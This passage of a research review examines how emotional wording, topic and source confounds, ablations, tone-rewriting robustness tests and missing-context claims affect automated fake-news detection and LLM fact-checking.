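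In *The Language of Fake News*, Grieve and Woodfield (2023) regard such mismatches as a general fault of the field. If the real news comes from newspapers and the fake news from blogs, the texts will differ in formality even if every blog post is true. The writers may also differ in education and professional training. In one widely used dataset built by BuzzFeed, more than 90% of the material from mainstream outlets was rated true, compared with about half of the material from extremist websites. A classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising the source, as with the GossipCop stories.

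Differences in topic can produce a false result too. Suppose that 3% of the words in health stories are emotional and 1% of those in business stories, whether the stories are true or not. If 70% of the false stories and 30% of the true ones are about health, the averages will be

false stories: 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 1% = 2.4%

true stories: 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%

The false stories would seem half as emotional again as the true ones, although there is no difference within either topic.

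Differences in style between credible and non-credible news can change direction from one topic to another. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (Francis, 2024) compared 41,172 North American articles on the economy, entertainment, health, science and sports, with equal numbers from credible and non-credible publishers in each topic. It measured grammar and style, not emotion. Credible articles were much more narrative than non-credible ones in economic news (d = 0.87) but somewhat less narrative in health news (d = 0.41). Non-credible articles used more persuasive language in entertainment (d = 0.45) and health (d = 0.42). Differences in science and sports were much smaller on most measures. An average over all five topics would depend on how many articles came from each.

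Genre matters even within a single outlet, because newspapers print both reports and opinion columns. A model in Veridica's analysis labelled an opinion article as manipulation with 99.7% certainty. The article contained emotional appeals and rhetorical questions, which are normal in a column and do not make its facts wrong.

The way fact-checkers choose claims may add another bias. They tend to check claims that are already spreading or likely to cause harm, and these may be more emotional than the many false claims that nobody checks. If so, comparing checked falsehoods with ordinary news would overstate how emotional falsehoods are in general.

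None of these studies measured how much of the usual difference in emotional wording comes from outlet, topic or genre. That would require true and false texts that match in all three, which are rare.

### One reporter's true and fabricated articles

Grieve and Woodfield used unusually well-matched groups of fabricated and genuine articles, all written by Jayson Blair for *The New York Times* during the same period. Blair resigned in 2003 after fabricating stories. The newspaper investigated the 73 articles he had published over the previous six months and identified 37 as fabricated. After leaving out short and jointly written articles, the researchers had 36 fabricated and 28 genuine ones, about 57,000 words in all.

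They measured 49 grammatical features and compared every fabricated article with every genuine one. Their measure of effect size, Cliff's delta, is

delta = (pairs in which the fabricated article has more − pairs in which it has less) / (all pairs)

The effect size ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no overall difference. The signs here follow the researchers' results, in which positive values mean more of a feature in the fabricated articles. The researchers found differences above their threshold for a small effect in 28 features. The genuine articles had longer words (−0.56) and more nouns (−0.49), which pack more information into a sentence. The fabricated articles had more pronouns and present-tense verbs. Blair introduced quotations with "says" 56 times in the fabricated articles and used the word only once in the genuine ones.

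The study did not measure emotions such as anger or fear. The closest feature it measured was emphatics, words and phrases such as "really", "just" and "a lot" that add emphasis. Their median rate was 0.49 per hundred words in the fabricated articles and 0.31 in the genuine ones. The delta of 0.41 is a medium effect on the researchers' scale, but the difference is fewer than two emphatics in a 1,000-word article, which an editor would hardly notice.

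The fabricated and genuine articles still differed in topic. Thirteen of the fabricated articles, but none of the genuine ones, were about the effects of the Iraq war at home, and many of these were about soldiers' families. Measured with a word list, the fabricated group would probably have shown more fear and sadness simply because those stories were about missing and wounded soldiers. Grieve and Woodfield therefore repeated the comparison using only the articles about a series of sniper attacks near Washington, which made up most of the collection. Half of the 28 differences remained above the threshold, including those in word length, nouns and emphatics.

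One man wrote somewhat differently when he made things up, but the reason may have little to do with lying itself. Grieve and Woodfield suggest that he wrote his fabricated articles in a hurry, with less time to edit them into dense prose, and that adding detail would have forced him to invent more. They attribute other differences to a lack of conviction. A fabricator with plenty of time might write differently from him.

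They also argue that an intent to deceive can affect how someone writes, but that a person who repeats a falsehood in good faith has the same purpose as an honest reporter, so there is no clear reason for their wording to differ. Fact-checkers' labels usually record whether a claim is false, not whether its author knew it was. A collection of false claims will therefore mix lies with honest mistakes, which weakens any trace of deception in the wording.

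### Emotion and the spread of rumours

Emotional language may help a claim to spread whether or not it is true. Pröllochs and colleagues studied this using 126,301 Twitter cascades, each made up of a tweet about a rumour and its retweets. The cascades covered 2,448 rumours that fact-checkers had examined between 2006 and 2017. The researchers compared true and false rumours, controlling for factors such as the first user's follower count.

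False rumours whose replies were one standard deviation more positive reached 61% more users and lasted 38% longer. They also spread more widely when the shares of anger, trust and anticipation were higher. True rumours spread further when the replies were more negative.

A rumour's spread and its truth need to be analysed separately. Replies to false rumours were more negative on average than replies to true ones, but the false rumours that spread furthest tended to have more positive replies. A program that treated negative replies as a sign of falsehood would therefore be least likely to flag some of the false rumours that reached the most people.

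The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Pröllochs and colleagues report associations and make no causal claims. People write replies while a rumour is spreading, so a larger audience may change the tone of the replies, rather than the tone attracting a larger audience.

### What readers' anger means

*Emotions in misinformation studies* (Lühring, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) found that anger at a false story often meant the story had not manipulated the reader. In a German-language survey in Austria in December 2021, 422 people saw 12 true and 12 false news items about Covid-19. After each item, they wrote down their first thought, rated the item's accuracy and reported their emotions.

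False items made participants angrier than true ones, by 0.67 points on a six-point scale. Fear and sadness did not differ significantly. In the written responses, angry words made up 3.7% of the words about false items and 1.1% of those about true items. The words most typical of responses to false items included the German for "bullshit", "nonsense" and "fake". Many participants were evidently angry because they had recognised that the items were false.

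Participants who were especially good or bad at recognising false items reported more anger than those in between. People who agreed more with common myths about Covid-19 were slightly less angry about the false items and angrier about the true ones. Participants who felt more anxious about a false item were more likely to consider it accurate.

Lühring and colleagues also separated these reactions from the mood people were in beforehand. An earlier American study found that people in a more emotional state were worse at telling false news from true. The Austrian survey did not confirm this, though its participants reported their mood over the past few days instead of at that moment. They were mostly left of centre and well educated, and they rated the false items as only 23% accurate on average. In a group that believed more of the false items, a smaller share of the anger would probably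 come from recognising them as false.

Angry replies are therefore an ambiguous signal for a fact-checking system. They may come from readers who have spotted a false claim or from readers who reject a true one, and counting angry words does not distinguish between the two.

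## How much emotional wording improves detection

On average, true and false texts differ only slightly in emotional wording, but a classifier can combine small differences with other signals. Researchers can learn little about the effect of emotion from the classifier's total score alone, because it also uses the text itself and sometimes the speaker's record or readers' comments. To measure what emotion features contribute, they run an ablation, in which they remove those features and compare the scores with and without them.

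### Adding emotion scores to a text

The simplest method joins emotion scores to the text's embedding. The language model BERT-base, for example, turns a claim into 768 numbers. A program can append five scores, for anger, disgust, sadness, fear and joy, and calculate

p(false) = σ(w · e + u · v + b)

Here e is the embedding, v holds the emotion scores, and σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and u and the constant b. Emotional words already affect the embedding, so the separate scores can improve the prediction only if they add information the embedding lacks.

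One set of scores for a whole article also ignores where the emotion occurs. Ghanem, Ponzetto and colleagues (2021), in *FakeFlow*, tested whether fake articles arrange it differently, for instance by putting more fear at the beginning. Their system works in six steps:

1. It cuts the article into ten segments. The average article in their data has 422 words, so a typical segment has about 42.
2. It counts words from several lists in each segment, which gives 23 scores. They cover eight emotions, positive and negative sentiment, ten moral categories such as harm and loyalty, abstract and easily pictured words, and exaggerations such as "terrifying".
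3. A neural network that detects telling words and phrases summarises the topic of each segment in another list of numbers.
4. The system joins the two lists for each segment, and a further layer gives more weight to some segments than to others, depending on the rest of the article.
5. A second network processes the ten sets of 23 scores in order, forwards and backwards, so its output for one segment depends on the emotions before and after it.
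6. The system multiplies the results of steps 4 and 5, averages them over the segments and converts the average to a probability that the article is fake.

Fear is an example of why the order might matter. Its average score was 0.238 in both fake and real articles, but between the first segment and the last, it fell from 0.265 to 0.226 in fake articles and from 0.254 to 0.250 in real ones. A single score for the whole article would hide this difference. The difference is small, though, and Ghanem and colleagues do not report how much individual articles vary around these averages.

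On social media, a system can also compare the emotion of a post with that of its replies. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection*, calculate the same scores for both and define

gap = (p − mean(r), p − max(r))

where p holds the scores of the post and r those of the replies. Suppose a cheerful post scores 0 for anger and its three replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The replies have a mean of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9, so the two gaps for anger are −0.5 and −0.9. The classifier receives the gaps along with the scores themselves.

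The emotional gap between a false post and its replies can be small or large, as two examples from the Chinese platform Weibo show. One post angrily reported that a family of seven had died in a violent house demolition, and the replies were angry at the government too, so the gap was small. The other celebrated the resignation of Japan's prime minister, but its replies called the author stupid and naive, so the gap was large. Those readers had recognised the rumour, as had many of the angry participants in the Austrian survey. The gap therefore partly reflects people's own fact-checking, and a system can use it only after they have replied.

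A small gap is also ambiguous. If readers had instead been angry at whoever wrote the demolition story for inventing it, both the post and the replies would still have scored high for anger.

### Which differences could be chance

An ablation compares two versions of a system on the same test items. Let b be the number of items that only the full version gets right, and c the number that only the reduced version gets right. McNemar's test calculates

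z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Papers rarely report b and c, but the accuracies determine b − c and set limits on b + c.

FakeFlow was tested on 689 fake and 1,000 real articles. Removing the emotion scores lowered its accuracy from 96% to 91%, a difference of about 84 articles, and its macro-F1 from 0.96 to 0.90. *Emotion Detection for Misinformation*, a review by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), gives the lower macro-F1 as 0.91, which is the accuracy. The version with emotion scores misclassified about 68 articles and the version without them about 152, so at most 220 articles were misclassified by only one version. McNemar's test therefore gives a z of at least 5.7, which means the choice of test articles is very unlikely to explain the gap.

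It is less clear that emotion explains the improvement. With the 23 emotion scores alone, the system reached a macro-F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.37 for labeling every article real. The version without emotion also lacked the network that processes the scores in order, so it was a simpler system overall. A fairer comparison would keep that network and replace the emotion scores with counts of randomly chosen words.

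The same experiment provides the best argument against separate emotion scores. Longformer, a language model built for long texts, reached 0.97 without them. Its lead over FakeFlow was not statistically significant, but a model that processes the whole article can apparently do as well without a list of emotional words.

The real articles in the test were also easier to recognise because they came from the same collection of websites as the training data, while the fake ones came from a separate fact-checking site. A classifier could have identified the real articles by the websites' house style, and it's unclear how much of the 0.96 score depends on that.

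### Results from the 2023 review

Liu and colleagues list scores with and without emotion for many other systems. The table shows some of these scores, with FakeFlow's figure corrected. "Word vectors" are an older technique that gives a word the same numbers in every context, whereas BERT adjusts the numbers to the surrounding words.

| System | Data | Text model | F1 with emotion | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
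| SAME | GossipCop | Word vectors | 0.804 | 0.709 |
| SAME | PolitiFact | Word vectors | 0.772 | 0.709 |
| FakeFlow | Articles from many websites | Word vectors | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| EFN | Weibo | Word vectors | 0.874 | 0.859 |
| SSE-BERT | Weibo | BERT | 0.947 | 0.941 |
| Title and text comparison | PolitiFact | BERT | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| Mixture of experts | Weibo | BERT | 0.922 | 0.919 |
| Title and text comparison | GossipCop | BERT | 0.894 | 0.892 |

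In these examples, emotion features added between 1.5 and 9.5 points to systems with word vectors and less than one point to systems with BERT, which fits the Longformer result. A better text model probably captures most of the useful emotional wording by itself, but the comparison only suggests this because the systems differ in many other ways.

Some of the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The EFN study used 15,787 Weibo posts. If a tenth of them formed the test set, the gap of 1.5 points would be about 24 posts. That difference would not be significant at the 5% level if exactly one of the two models was right on more than about 150 posts. The PolitiFact collection has only 1,056 articles. If a fifth of them formed the test set, the gap of 0.6 points in the title and text comparison would be about one article.

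A few systems in the review, which learned to recognise emotion as an additional training task, lost much more. One fell from 79.5% accuracy to 45.1% without that task. This is worse than random guessing, which would be right about half the time, so removing the task probably disrupted training in a way that has little to do with emotional wording.

The review may also overstate the benefit in general because it covers only work that used emotion or sentiment, and researchers have little reason to propose an emotion-based system if the emotion features do not help. This selection can miss studies such as Naderi and Hirst's on parliamentary statements, in which sentiment features brought no improvement.

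### An "emotional" component without emotion scores

*Bridging Cognition and Emotion* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger drops in accuracy. The system uses an article's text, image and reader comments, plus comments that GPT-4o writes while posing as readers of different ages, genders and education levels. Removing the "emotional empathy" component lowered accuracy on PolitiFact articles from 90.6% to 84.9%.

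The drop amounts to 12 of about 212 test articles, since the full system made 20 errors and the reduced one made 32. Between 12 and 52 articles were therefore misclassified by only one of the two systems, which gives a z between 1.7 and 3.5 in McNemar's test. The difference may be real, but the published figures are not detailed enough to confirm it. On PHEME, a collection of tweets about breaking news, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, from 89.8% to 87.3%, or about 29 of roughly 1,160 items.

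Even a reliable difference in results with and without the component would show little about emotional wording, because the component does not measure it. The component contains an embedding of the article, an embedding of the comments and the absolute difference between the two. It uses no word list or emotion classifier. Removing it also leaves both embeddings in the rest of the system, so the system loses only the absolute difference, which a network could in principle recalculate.

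The other ablations suggest that the PolitiFact figures may be unstable. Removing the article's text altogether reduced the number of correctly classified articles by 16, only four more than removing the emotional component did. Wang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, and networks that start from different random weights can classify the same test set differently.

### Emotion and stance

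Comparing the emotions of a post and a reply can also help to identify the reply's stance. *Emotion-aware Dual Cross-Attentive Neural Network with Label Fusion for Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Rehman and colleagues, 2025) uses the NRC word list to find the strongest emotions in each text, embeds the names of those emotions and measures the distance between the post's embeddings and the reply's. The emotions would differ, for example, if a worried question about whether cracking one's joints causes arthritis received the unemotional reply "But how do you know for sure?"

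On a test set of 1,746 replies to rumours, removing emotion lowered macro-F1 from 51.5 to 48.9 out of 100. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 86.1%, a difference of eight replies. Macro-F1 fell more because denials and questions each make up only about 7% of the data, so a handful of replies can change it by several points.

A second test used 1,249 tweets about topics such as atheism and abortion. Without emotional information, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, or 23 tweets, and macro-F1 fell from 72.5 to 70.3. These tweets do not reply to anything, so the emotional distance must be between a tweet and only the name of its topic. A name such as "Feminist Movement" seems to express little emotion that a system could detect, so the improvement may have another cause.

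### Sentimental LIAR

*Sentimental LIAR* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2020) added emotion scores to LIAR, Wang's collection of PolitiFact statements. Commercial software from IBM scored each statement for five emotions, and Google's software scored its sentiment. In one example, a speaker says that John McCain called rules in favour of American products "disgraceful". The statement got 0.83 for disgust, presumably because of that word, although the disgust was McCain's, not the speaker's.

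Upadhayay and Behzadan report an accuracy of 70% and describe it as a 30% improvement over earlier results. They give the best earlier accuracy as 41.5%, so the difference is 28.5 percentage points. The two figures also come from different tasks. The earlier systems chose among PolitiFact's six ratings, while Upadhayay and Behzadan merged these into two, counting "true" and "mostly true" as true and the other four, including "half true", as false. George Osborne's half-true claim about disposable income would therefore count as false.

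Merging the six ratings into two labels makes guessing much more successful. With six ratings, always choosing the most common one is right for 20.8% of the test statements, so an accuracy of 41.5% is about 21 points better than guessing. With two labels, 65% of the statements are false, so an accuracy of 70% is only 5 points better than always answering "false".

The ablations show even less benefit from emotion. The table gives results for the design that reached 70%, in which another network processed BERT's output together with the added scores.

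| Information added to the text | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 0.53 |
| Emotion | 65.5% | 0.61 |
| Emotion and the speaker's record | 70.0% | 0.64 |
| Emotion, the speaker's record and sentiment | 69.9% | 0.64 |

Adding emotion alone lowered accuracy by more than three points. The best result came from adding both emotion and the speaker's record, which counts how often PolitiFact had given that person each of its lower ratings. No experiment added the record without emotion, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

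The best version was right on 15 more of the roughly 1,284 test statements than the version with text alone. That difference would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 59 statements, or less than 5% of the test set, that one version got right and the other got wrong. Two differently built networks could easily disagree more often than that.

Macro-F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.61 when emotion is added, but accuracy falls. This suggests that the classifier labelled more claims "true" and so recognised more of the rarer class. Emotion may have helped, but lowering the probability at which the classifier labels a claim "true" can have a similar effect, and the researchers did not test that simpler change.

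### What classifiers learn from style

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) found early evidence that writing style alone may not identify fake news well. They studied 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked, from nine political publishers (three mainstream, three far left and three far right). Style distinguished partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, and satire from both with an F1 of 0.81, but the F1 for fake news was only 0.46.

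Partisan publishers produced 97% of the 299 fake articles, but they also published many true ones. A classifier that recognises partisan style will flag those too. Left-wing and right-wing articles resembled each other more than either resembled mainstream articles, so the style probably reflects one-sided writing in general. Text models have improved greatly since then, but one that recognises partisan style better will still flag true partisan articles.

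### Changing the tone of an article

Researchers can measure how much a classifier relies on tone by changing the tone and keeping the facts. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to rewrite real articles in a negative tone and fake ones in a positive tone. The table shows macro-F1 out of 100 before and after the rewriting. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT, and SheepDog is a system trained to withstand changes in a publisher's style. The researchers used Llama and Qwen without further training.

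| Model | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, new tone | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, new tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

The PolitiFact test set had only 90 articles, half of them fake, so RoBERTa's drop amounts to about 19 articles. Chance alone doesn't explain a drop that large, and the 1,584 GossipCop articles show the same pattern. The two models trained on labelled news dropped the most on both datasets. They may have learned from the labels to associate tone with falsehood, but Llama and Qwen also started closer to chance, so their scores had less room to fall.

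Some of the loss may not be due to tone, because some rewrites changed the facts. An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with the originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions preserved the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because they altered quotations. In the main test, the real articles were the ones rewritten in a negative tone. If a rewrite misquoted someone, the article was no longer entirely true, and a model that labeled it fake was not clearly wrong. With only ten articles checked per tone, even the perfect result for neutral versions is compatible with errors in up to about a quarter of all neutral versions.

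When Tahmasebi and colleagues gave Llama a positive, a negative and a neutral version of every article, it tended to judge neutral articles real and emotional ones fake. They had expected models to treat positive articles as real and negative ones as fake. Of the 267 fake GossipCop stories that Llama had correctly identified in their original form, it called 128 real in a neutral tone, compared with 26 in a positive tone and 34 in a negative one. Of the 633 real stories it had correctly identified, it called 81 fake in a neutral tone, 260 in a positive tone and 299 in a negative one.

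Not every detector has this bias. On the neutral versions of the GossipCop stories, SheepDog recognised 96% of the fake ones but only 7% of the real ones, so it called almost everything fake. SheepDog may have reacted to traces of the language model's rewriting other than the change in tone, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

The researchers also tried to remove the reliance on tone. Their system, AdSent, is a version of Llama trained on neutral versions of the articles. It reached a macro-F1 of 87.8 on the neutral PolitiFact articles, compared with 83.0 for SheepDog. AdSent classified 79 of the 90 articles correctly and SheepDog 75, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap on GossipCop was far larger, with macro-F1 scores of about 78 for AdSent and 40 for SheepDog.

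AdSent scored 89.9 on the original PolitiFact articles, classifying two more correctly than it did on the neutral ones. A classifier can evidently score well on this dataset with little help from tone. It is unclear how much of this is due to the neutral training, because AdSent is built on a much larger model than SheepDog. The results don't include the same Llama model trained on the original articles and tested on the neutral ones, which would help separate the two effects. AdSent also receives no evidence, so it must still judge an article by its content and style, together with whatever Llama learned before this training.

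## Claims that mislead through missing context

A claim can agree with the evidence and still mislead by leaving out a fact that would change how readers understand it. PolitiFact's ratings take such omissions into account. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) summarises "Half True" as covering statements that leave out important details or take things out of context. PolitiFact replaced its "Barely True" rating with "Mostly False" in July 2011, and Selby (2011), in *Introducing, Mostly False*, defined the new rating as a claim that has some truth in it but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression". A system that checks only whether evidence supports the words of a claim can easily rate such claims too highly.

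### How accurate material misleads

PolitiFact checked the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had gone up, but electricity prices had risen even faster under George W. Bush. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) uses the claim to show how a true statement can mislead when it leaves out a relevant comparison.

Suppose a search finds two sentences. One, invented here, confirms the claim: "Utility bills are higher than when Obama took office." The other, from the fact-check, supplies the missing comparison: "Rates rose at a significantly faster pace under Bush than they did under Obama." The Jaccard overlap with the claim is 5/12 (0.42) for the first sentence and 2/19 (0.11) for the second. An embedding model would probably narrow this gap by relating "rates" to "bills", but it would still measure similarity, not importance. An entailment model would label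 the first sentence "supports" and the second probably "neither", since a faster rise under Bush is compatible with higher bills under Obama. Both labels would be correct, but together they would result in a misleading claim being rated as supported. The emotion score would be close to zero because the claim is plainly worded.

A second example combines an old event presented as new with a false caption on a genuine photograph. In May 2016, the Italian Navy released a picture of an overcrowded migrant boat that was wrecked off the Libyan coast. Social media users later shared it as if it showed a 2023 disaster off Greece, with captions such as "Over 300 Pakistanis have lost their lives in #Greece". *MultiCaption* (Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) takes the case from fact-checkers at the news agency AFP.

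The new caption would closely match reports of the 2023 disaster, and an entailment model would classify those reports as supporting it, because the disaster did happen. Neither score takes the date of the picture into account. The wording of the Navy's caption doesn't contradict the new one either, because there were two shipwrecks. A system could detect the conflict only if its input showed that both captions describe the same photograph. The new caption would get a high emotion score, but so could an honest report of the disaster, which would also mention lost lives.

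A quotation can mislead when a speaker repeats someone's words but supplies their subject. In a 2016 presidential debate, Hillary Clinton told Donald Trump that he had said "go ahead, enjoy yourselves, folks" about "a potential nuclear competition in Asia". Trump replied, "I didn't say nuclear." Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information*, give the exchange as an example of the disputes that fact-checkers pick out. A similarity search for the quoted words would favour the speech they came from, whatever its subject. An entailment model given only the matching sentence could confirm the words but not what they referred to. A word list would count "enjoy" as positive, although Clinton was making a serious accusation.

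Misleading omissions usually leave the topic of a text unchanged, so similarity scores miss them. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found this in news previews, where misleading headlines mostly changed the perspective on a story. Emotion scores don't solve this problem. In *RCMN* (2026), models could often infer from a claim and its context how emotionally arousing the message was, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information.

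### Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone

In another debate that year, Clinton said Trump thought climate change was a hoax by the Chinese, and Trump answered, "I did not." Five of nine news organisations checked that answer. A search for those three words would find nothing useful, but a program could search for "Donald Trump did not call climate change a Chinese hoax" instead.

Atanasova and colleagues measured the value of such context before language models made automatic rewriting easy. They trained a program to rank 5,415 sentences from four debates by how much they deserved checking. At least one news organisation had checked 880 of the sentences. Letting the program use the surrounding turns, including their length, topics and negations, raised mean average precision, which measures how close to the top the checked sentences appear, by 4.2 points out of 100. The program was predicting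 which claims journalists choose to check, not whether the claims are true. In a separate test on the accuracy of answers in an online forum, context and discourse features together added 4.5 points.

For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had human annotators rewrite claims to include necessary details from the fact-checking articles. A claim such as "we have 21 million unemployed" is impossible to check without knowing who "we" are. The annotators also recorded each claim's speaker, publisher, date and most relevant place. Knowing the speaker can reveal the argument behind a claim. "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks" makes little sense without knowing that the speaker believed manufacturers needed a chemical extracted from sharks.

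Systems tested on AVeriTeC receive claims that people have already clarified using a finished fact-check. These systems would probably do worse on posts as people write them.

An automatic rewrite can also add the wrong context. If a program added the shipwreck photograph's true date to the claim, the result would be "This picture shows a shipwreck in 2016", which is true, so the system would approve a statement nobody made. The program should instead add the date and place that readers of the post would assume.

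### PrimeFacts

Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, tested rewriting evidence, instead of claims, to stand alone. Their dataset, PrimeFacts, covers 13,106 PolitiFact articles. They assumed that journalists add links to sentences that contain important evidence, and used 49,718 links to find those sentences. A language model then rewrote each sentence so that it made sense outside the article. For example, "He took office in 2019" might become "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". In a third version, the model ignored the links and wrote its own list of evidence from the whole article.

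To test retrieval, the researchers used each claim as a BM25 query over the evidence from all the articles. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/r over the queries, where r is the position of the first sentence from the claim's own fact-check. A query scores 0 if no such sentence is in the top ten. To test verification, they gave models the evidence from the claim's own article and asked for a verdict. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

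| Evidence | Mean reciprocal rank | Macro-F1, two verdicts | Macro-F1, five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked sentences, unchanged | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Linked sentences, rewritten | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Model's own list | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Rewriting raised the retrieval score by 0.03 to 0.15 with the other five models. Some of this gain may be artificial, because the rewriting model received the claim along with the article. It could therefore add words from the claim to the evidence, and BM25 gives higher scores for shared words. Hiding the claim during rewriting would give a fairer test. The better verdicts are stronger support for rewriting, because the models received the evidence directly and didn't depend on BM25.

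Neither test shows that rewriting solves the problem of missing context. Every claim already had a fact-check in the collection, and the two-verdict test left out all the claims rated "half true". Performance was much lower in the five-verdict test, which included those claims.

### Asking about what a claim leaves out

A checker can also split a claim into questions. *Beware of deception* (2023) includes a Florida Democratic Party advertisement that PolitiFact rated half true. The advertisement said that Rick Scott, then the state's governor, "cut education to pay for even more tax breaks" for corporations. A checker could ask whether Scott cut education, whether he cut corporate taxes, and whether the first cut paid for the second. PolitiFact objected that the connection between the two cuts was less clear than the advertisement implied.

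Questions based on a claim's wording can still fail to reveal an omission. In the utility bill example, the answer to "Are bills higher?" is "yes". The useful question is whether bills rose unusually fast under Obama, which a fact-checker would think to ask only by considering that readers are likely to blame his policies for the increase.

Tang and colleagues designed a system called TRACER to look for such conclusions. It reconsiders another program's verdict in five steps:

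1. A classifier separates evidence that the claim already presents from evidence that it leaves out.
2. A language model writes down the conclusion that the claim invites.
3. The model lists assumptions behind that conclusion, such as that bills rose faster than before.
4. It judges whether the conclusion would become less likely if each assumption were false, and drops the assumptions that make no difference.
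5. The system collects omitted evidence for or against the remaining assumptions and decides whether to change the verdict.

The researchers tested TRACER on 2,000 PolitiFact claims from 2020 to 2025, including 406 in a combined "half-true" class. They added it to HiSS, a program that splits a claim into smaller claims and checks each one. With TRACER, the share of half-true claims that HiSS recognised rose from 37.9% to 66.8%, a gain of about 117 claims, but the system also wrongly labelled about 86 more claims as half-true. The F1 score for this class rose from 44.4 to 60.5 out of 100.

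An ablation suggests that the implied conclusion and the assumptions both matter. Adding only the conclusion raised F1 on half-truths from 44.4 to 50.9, and adding the assumptions raised it to 61.2. The fourth step lowered this score to 60.5 but reduced false alarms and raised macro-F1 over all three classes from 61.7 to 65.7.

TRACER had an important advantage over a system that checks new claims because its evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, without the final ruling, and a journalist had already found the missing facts. The labels also cover only some misleading omissions, because Tang and colleagues combined "Mostly True" with "Half True" but counted "Mostly False" as false, although Selby's definition of that rating is about ignored facts.

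Some systems look for omissions by comparing an article with related coverage. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts what an article leaves out into eight types, such as background, comparisons and possible consequences. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact so that the classifier can use the fact's content as well as the type of omission. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* also explores using a language model to supply missing context when no related coverage is available, but the model may invent an omission.

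### When the evidence points both ways

AVeriTeC's label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers many of these claims. Systems have done badly on this label from the start, and they still did in the 2025 competition that Akhtar and colleagues describe. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports F1 scores near zero for several designs. The system's developers also tried training a classifier to detect only this label, but it didn't work, and they blamed the shortage of examples. About 196 of the 3,068 training claims have the label.

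A shortage of training examples can't be the whole explanation, because language models that need no such training also struggle. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the annotators' evidence mixed with passages about other claims. Of 45 claims with conflicting evidence, the smallest model judged seven correctly, two others judged one each, and the fourth judged none. They also tried a procedure in which some model calls proposed quotations for and against the claim and another call audited them. None of the six versions they tested judged any of the 45 claims correctly. The procedure could return "conflicting" only if the audit accepted evidence on both sides, which almost never happened.

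In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) obtained much better results with 150 claims from this class, again using the annotators' evidence. The table also shows accuracy on 100 claims whose correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted".

| Model | Conflicting claims labelled correctly | Conflicting claims given a one-sided verdict | Accuracy on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.3% | 29.3% | 80% |
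| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 30.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.3% | 48.0% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 72.0% | 21.3% | 68% |

Mistral's high score on conflicting claims came partly from overusing the label, which it also gave to 18% of the one-sided claims. The instructions greatly helped all four models. They described the label in detail, told the models not to give a mixed case a one-sided verdict, and included three examples, all answered "conflicting". When Xu only named the four labels, the models gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Differences in instructions may therefore explain part of the gap between the two studies, along with differences between the models.

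Xu also tested whether the models had missed the conflict or had noticed it but left it out of their verdicts. In a new conversation, Xu gave each model the same evidence and asked whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered "yes" for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. For claims they had correctly judged one-sided, GPT-5.6 Terra answered "yes" only 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 12%. These two models could often identify the conflict when asked directly, even though their verdicts didn't reflect it.

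Making the model list the evidence for and against a claim before it gives a verdict reduced the one-sided verdicts from 44 to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 45 to 33 for Claude Sonnet 5, but increased them from 32 to 37 for Mistral. Rejecting verdicts with low confidence is less promising, because one-sided verdicts can have high confidence. A panel of three older models refuted "face masks cause hypoxia" with an average confidence of 0.96. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a warning about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease.

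Many readers would consider "refuted" a fair verdict on that claim, so some of the errors in these tests may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators. Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on verdicts overall, but not on this class separately. Xu planned an independent human review of the labels but did not complete it.

### False captions on genuine photographs

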